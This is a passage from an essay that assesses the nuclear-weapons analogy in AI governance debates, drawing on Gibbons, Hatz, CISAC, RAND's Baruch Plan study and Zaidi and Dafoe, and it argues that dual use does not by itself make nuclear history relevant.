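Gibbons makes a comparison that has nothing to do with dual use. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But unlike a nuclear order, which causes harm directly, a model causes harm later, through people who misuse it, so a company or government has some chance to intervene, at least if the company still controls access to the model.

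Another criticism is that the comparison encourages extreme thinking. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security studies centre, CISAC, warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. Huang objected to the same habit on commercial grounds, telling Patel that people who treated AI as a nuclear bomb would frighten the country away from it.

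Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. One use is as a source of concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2022, Stafford and colleagues built a model of competition over AI that combined nuclear arms races with commercial races for patents. They found that spending more on safety could increase the danger, because it encouraged competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

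Second, nuclear history offers warnings. In a 2025 RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues take the failed Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The critics' explanations of why an IAEA for AI would fail are useful in the same way.

Third, the nuclear comparison makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, so an international monopoly on the most powerful AI is at least worth debating.

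This is a good defence of careful historical research, which is mostly what Hatz reviewed, but a poor defence of a remark like Amodei's, which invokes the fear of nuclear weapons without examining any nuclear policy. The second and third uses can also conflict. Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down, and the postwar plan for international control failed, so the precedents that make bold ideas respectable are also evidence that governments reject such ideas.

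Hatz's three uses are reasons to keep studying nuclear history, but they do not show that dual use made it relevant. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites on this point, acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a single case. The civilian value of reactors, the fear of nuclear war and the rivalry between two superpowers all shaped the system that produced the IAEA and the NPT. With only one such history, nobody can test whether the system would have worked without one of those influences.
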